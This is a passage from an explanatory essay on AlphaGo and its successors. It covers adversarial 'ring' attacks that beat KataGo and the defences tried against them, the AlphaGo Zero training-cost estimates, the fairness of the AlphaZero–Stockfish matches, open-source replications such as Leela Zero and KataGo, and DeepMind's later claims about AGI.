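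KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attacking program lost to amateurs. A strong Go player on the team studied its games and used the same trick without a computer to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, once after giving it nine extra stones. Other people repeated the trick against several other programs. DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017, so nobody has tried the trick on the program that beat Lee.

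These games are the best support for fhe's guess. A trained human sees the ring as a single group that is running out of room, but KataGo somehow fails to detect this. The programs probably represent ordinary groups adequately, since they could hardly play so strongly otherwise, but their method fails on a shape that beginners can learn to handle.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then almost stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won 47% of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested this defence and two more:

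| Defence | Result against a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on known ring positions | Attacker won 56% against a May 2024 KataGo, even with 65,536 positions searched per move |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | Attacker won 81% at 512 positions per move, using under 5% of the defender's training computation |
| Replacing the type of neural network | Ring attacks still worked |

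The defences stopped known attacks, and more search usually made attacks harder. But Tseng and colleagues found that small variations on the ring, which make little difference to a person, still got through. Since changing the network did not help, they suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself is unlikely to have its blind spots exposed, because its opponent shares them. This weakens any argument from AlphaGo's strength to general intelligence, because even within a single game the programs had learned something narrower than their results suggested.

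### Moving the goalposts

People impressed by AlphaGo have often complained that sceptics change the test whenever a machine passes it. In a 2019 Hacker News thread about hype, one user wrote that people think a problem requires AI until someone solves it, then call the solution a basic algorithm. Another replied that people had often assumed a narrow task needed AGI and been wrong. This user defined AGI as matching an average person at any mental task and said that the definition had not changed.

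The reply is right about Go. Anyone who had said that only a generally intelligent machine could win at Go was wrong about what the game requires, rather than about general intelligence. Sceptics who called AlphaGo narrow in 2016 were not moving the goalposts if they had already said that general intelligence would take more than winning a game.

The argument resurfaced in a May 2026 thread. One user recalled Kasparov's 1989 claim that no machine would ever beat him, and another said that people had changed their standards after 1997 by dismissing Deep Blue as brute force. A third answered that Deep Blue was brute force in a way that AlphaGo was not. That is fair, because AlphaGo examined far fewer positions.

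In the same thread, a user suggested training a language model only on texts from before Newton to see whether it could invent calculus. Someone replied that humanity had run that experiment in the 17th century, and only a few people out of millions had succeeded. This suggestion does raise the standard for machines, because a test that almost everyone fails cannot measure whether a machine matches an average person. Hassabis also sets an exceptional standard when he writes that a truly creative AGI should be able to invent a game as deep as Go, not just a new strategy for playing it.

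The Newton proposal does point to a real difference between AlphaZero and today's general models. AlphaZero could learn without human games because the rules of Go let it play unlimited practice games and determined who won each one. No comparable rules exist for history, medicine or ordinary conversation, and general models learn about them largely from what people have written. In that respect they are more like the AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol, which started from human games, than like AlphaZero.

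## How did commenters judge DeepMind and Google?

DeepMind wanted a general learner from the start and used games to develop one. When Google bought the company in January 2014, its website was a single page advertising "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms", the news agency AFP reported in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). In a post after the match in Seoul, reproduced by History of Information, DeepMind wrote that its founders had set out in 2010 to create general-purpose AI that could learn on its own. They hoped it would eventually help with problems such as climate change and diagnosing disease. DeepMind called the win a small but significant step and conceded that it was "still a long way" from a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

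Google confirmed the purchase but not the price. The technology news site Re/code put it at $400 million in a report excerpted in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014), while AFP cited reports of up to $500 million. Re/code's sources said the deal was largely a way to acquire AI talent and that Google's chief executive, Larry Page, had led it himself.

Hassabis also began setting up an ethics board inside Google to consider the possible downsides of advanced AI. 9to5Google quotes him as saying, with a laugh, that DeepMind was still playing Atari games, though it was "on the first rungs of the ladder". In an MIT Technology Review profile quoted in the blog post *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he said that his engineers did not yet need ethics advice because they were "nowhere near anything we would be worried about". Hacker News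 users judged more immediate matters, such as the company's chips, its spending and the programs it did not release.

### Research and hardware together

In *Hacker News Comments on Match 1*, clickok contrasted Deep Blue with AlphaGo, the work of a company "on the cutting edge of both research and hardware". The contrast is fair for the research but less so for the hardware, since IBM also built special chips for Deep Blue. A Hacker News user later put that project's cost at over $100 million across a decade. But IBM's chips could only play chess, while Google already used neural networks for image recognition, speech recognition and search ranking, so it had other uses for chips that ran them quickly. DeepMind could use hardware that Google wanted anyway, which also makes AlphaGo's cost hard to work out.

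### Where the $35 million figure comes from

The Hacker News user btilly put the cost of training AlphaGo at about $35 million. That number matches an estimate in a blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), which concerns AlphaGo Zero and not the program that beat Lee. Its author wanted to know what an outsider would pay Google to repeat the experiment on rented TPUs, and reasoned as follows:

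- A machine with four TPUs that takes 0.4 seconds per move can make 648,000 moves in 72 hours.
- The three-day training run produced 4.9 million games. At 211 moves each, that is about 1.03 billion moves, which would need 1,595 machines, or 6,380 TPUs.
- At the March 2018 price of $6.50 per TPU per hour, three days would cost about $3 million.
- The 40-day run produced 29 million games with a network twice as deep, so the author multiplied by 29/4.9 and then by 2, which gives about $35.4 million.

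The author added that the rental price probably included a healthy profit for Google and that the total left out researchers' salaries.

When the post reached the front page of Hacker News in June 2020, some users thought the cost estimate was too high and others thought it was too low. One called the training a "PR stunt" and argued that Google built the chips anyway, so the real cost was perhaps 20,000 (the user named no currency), well below the 100,000 or so that the publicity must have cost. Another pointed out that busy chips use far more electricity than idle ones. A third thought the research cost at least ten times the published estimate, because DeepMind must have tried many unreported designs.

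Later estimates give some support to the third user's point. In *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), the research group Epoch AI estimated costs for 124 systems, but it counted only the final training run and warned that its figures could be several times too high or too low. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training of released models. That is the same factor of ten, though for a different company and a different kind of AI.

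Another user objected that the estimate has each machine play one game at a time, when a TPU can evaluate positions from many games at once. AlphaZero's training figures suggest that this objection is right. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs to generate 21 million practice games of Go for AlphaZero. Judging by the pace they report, this took about 34 hours, so each TPU produced about 124 games per hour. The blog post's assumptions imply fewer than 11. AlphaZero ran half as many simulations per move, which explains a factor of two in the difference. If AlphaGo Zero otherwise used its chips as efficiently as AlphaZero did, its 40-day run would have cost an outsider about $6 million. This is only a rough correction, because DeepMind may have become more efficient between the two projects.

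The user cookingboy asked how AlphaZero would do with only as much processing power as a person. No one knows how to convert a brain's processing power into a number of chips, but their power use can be roughly compared. According to the cost estimate, the 6,380 TPUs used as much power as 12,760 human brains, which corresponds to 40 watts per chip and 20 watts per brain. AlphaZero used four TPUs in a match, which at the same rates drew as much power as eight brains, not counting the rest of the machine.

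AlphaZero therefore used far more computing to learn than to play. Limiting it to one brain's worth of power during a game would weaken it, but probably not to the level of an ordinary player, since even the original AlphaGo's policy network could beat the best earlier Go programs without searching. With the same limit during training, AlphaZero would have needed about 39 years to play its practice games of Go.

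### Was the match against Stockfish fair?

AlphaZero's 100-game match against Stockfish in 2017 drew more specific complaints. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of memory for its hash table, where a chess program stores positions already analysed to avoid repeating the work. Both programs had exactly one minute per move.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, thought the result meant little under these conditions. In a statement that Pineta reposted in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*, he said Stockfish's developers had worked hard to make it recognise critical moments and spend longer on them, but a fixed minute per move prevented it from doing this. He also said DeepMind had used a year-old version, with far more threads than anyone had properly tested.

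The small hash table was another handicap. At 70 million positions a second, Stockfish examined about 4.2 billion positions in a minute. Its one-gigabyte table had room for only about two bits per position, so it had to discard nearly all its results. A chess enthusiast who raised this problem in the forum thread *Alpha Zero* nevertheless guessed that the handicap was smaller than AlphaZero's margin of victory.

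People disagreed most about the processors. In *Checkmate* (2017), the AI researcher Jose Camacho-Collados told The Register that the set-up did not seem fair because AlphaZero had much more processing power, and the reporter compared the match to a supercar racing a Ford Focus. The enthusiast in *Alpha Zero* had seen figures of 50 to 100 trillion operations a second for Google's chips, compared with perhaps one trillion for Stockfish's. On another forum, vvarkey's *AlphaGo and Stockfish played on similar hardware* took the opposite view, but did not count the computing used for training.

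Counting operations cannot settle this. A TPU performs huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, which suits a neural network, but it would be nearly useless for Stockfish's search, which consists of long chains of decisions. Running both programs on the same chip would therefore have put one of them at a severe disadvantage.

DeepMind answered most of the complaints a year later. In the post *AlphaZero* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues called the 2017 results preliminary and presented a fuller evaluation in *Science*. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, reported that this time Stockfish managed its own time and used the same configuration as in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading competition between chess programs.

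| | 2017 match | 2018 main match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours each, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads | 44 CPUs |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Implied Elo lead | about 100 | about 52 |

The last row applies the Elo formula to the scores. AlphaZero's lead was about half as large in the second match, so the critics were probably right that the first set-up had exaggerated its lead. But AlphaZero still won clearly. In further tests, it also beat the newer Stockfish 9 and a Stockfish with a book of prepared openings, and it won with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Stockfish won when AlphaZero had a thirtieth. Hardware was still a possible objection, but AlphaZero's win with a tenth of the time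 makes it hard to believe that the chips alone decided the match.

The argument over Stockfish also took attention away from stronger results. *Truth from Zero* (2017), a computer science blog post, rates AlphaZero's achievements in Go and shogi above its score against Stockfish.

### What KataGo gave the public

Only DeepMind could run the second match, because nobody else had AlphaZero. The company had not released AlphaGo Zero's code either, as pookpooi told other Go players in *AlphaGo second paper released* on the day the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared. A Hacker News user in June 2020 was still wondering whether the code and the trained network would "ever see the light of day", and another thought it sad to spend so much on a program that nobody could use to play chess.

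However, DeepMind had published its method, and that was enough for others to copy it. The programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero, and volunteers supplied the computing. In the same thread, someone who had worked on Leela Zero estimated that its training took about 20 million games, each lasting roughly a minute on a fast GPU, or about 330,000 GPU-hours in total. Users argued over whether this made it cheap, since donated computing is not free.

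The user bnprks brought up KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu developed with computing donated by his employer, the trading firm Jane Street. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who built his own version of AlphaGo, said in the interview *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026) that KataGo had cut the computing needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40. According to KataGo's developers, a run on about 29 GPUs reached superhuman strength in three to six days. After about 40 days, with a few more GPUs, it began to match or beat Leela Zero in some tests. Jang was not certain that KataGo was stronger than AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, and no one outside DeepMind can test this by playing KataGo against them.

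KataGo is also more useful to amateurs because it estimates the score as well as the chance of winning, so a learner can see how many points a bad move lost. A player in the June 2020 thread said that members of a local Go club could now review a whole game with free software instead of waiting for a professional to visit. Jang said that most Go players who practise against an AI now use KataGo.

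KataGo's openness also exposed its faults. Wang and colleagues could train an attacker against it because they had the program and its network, and KataGo's developers could then try to repair the weakness. Outsiders would have had much more trouble finding a similar flaw in DeepMind's programs.

One user in that thread feared that AI would concentrate power in the richest companies. Another replied with a joke about computers so expensive that only the five richest kings of Europe would own them, implying that the technology would spread. This happened in Go, where a few years after DeepMind's win anyone with a good home computer could run a superhuman player. But Go is an easy case, because producing the training data takes only computing power, and even KataGo needed a wealthy firm's machines for training.

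### DeepMind's account ten years later

The user rhaps0dy distrusted an article Lee wrote for Google in 2024, seeing it as publicity. In Hassabis's anniversary essay of March 2026, Lee calls AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future". Lee's views may be sincere even though Google published them. Few people are better placed to describe the shock of losing to AlphaGo, but his opinion on what the match meant for the rest of AI carries less weight.

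The essay's audience figure is a better reason for caution. Hassabis writes that over 200 million people watched the match. In a March 2016 post, DeepMind reported that tens of millions had watched live streams in China and that a hashtag about the match had received 200 million page views on the Chinese social network Weibo. Page views don't measure how many people watched. Hassabis may have a later and fuller count, but he gives no source.

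The scientific results he lists are much better documented. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape. DeepMind then released predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better computer programs, found a new way to multiply matrices.

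DeepMind's view that AlphaGo led to all this is an interpretation, and it is stronger for some systems than for others. AlphaProof inherited AlphaZero's learning algorithm. AlphaEvolve resembles AlphaGo more loosely, in that it proposes candidates and keeps those that score well. AlphaFold 2's method did not come from AlphaGo. It learned from protein structures that scientists had already worked out in the laboratory, without self-play or tree search, though AlphaGo may have given DeepMind the confidence, money and staff to attempt protein structure prediction.

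In 2016 DeepMind wrote that it hoped to apply some of AlphaGo's techniques to other challenges, so Hassabis did not invent the connection afterwards. In December 2018 Silver told reporters that beating Lee had been "the beginning of the journey" to a general-purpose learning system, according to VentureBeat (2018). These statements show that DeepMind intended to go beyond Go, but not that it needed AlphaGo to build AlphaFold.

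The company's view of AGI has changed more. In 2016 it considered AGI "still a long way" off, and in 2026 Hassabis describes it as "on the horizon". He expects AGI to need AlphaGo's search and planning techniques, combined with Gemini's model of the world and specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much AlphaGo contributes to that combination, because Gemini, like AlphaGo, is proprietary.
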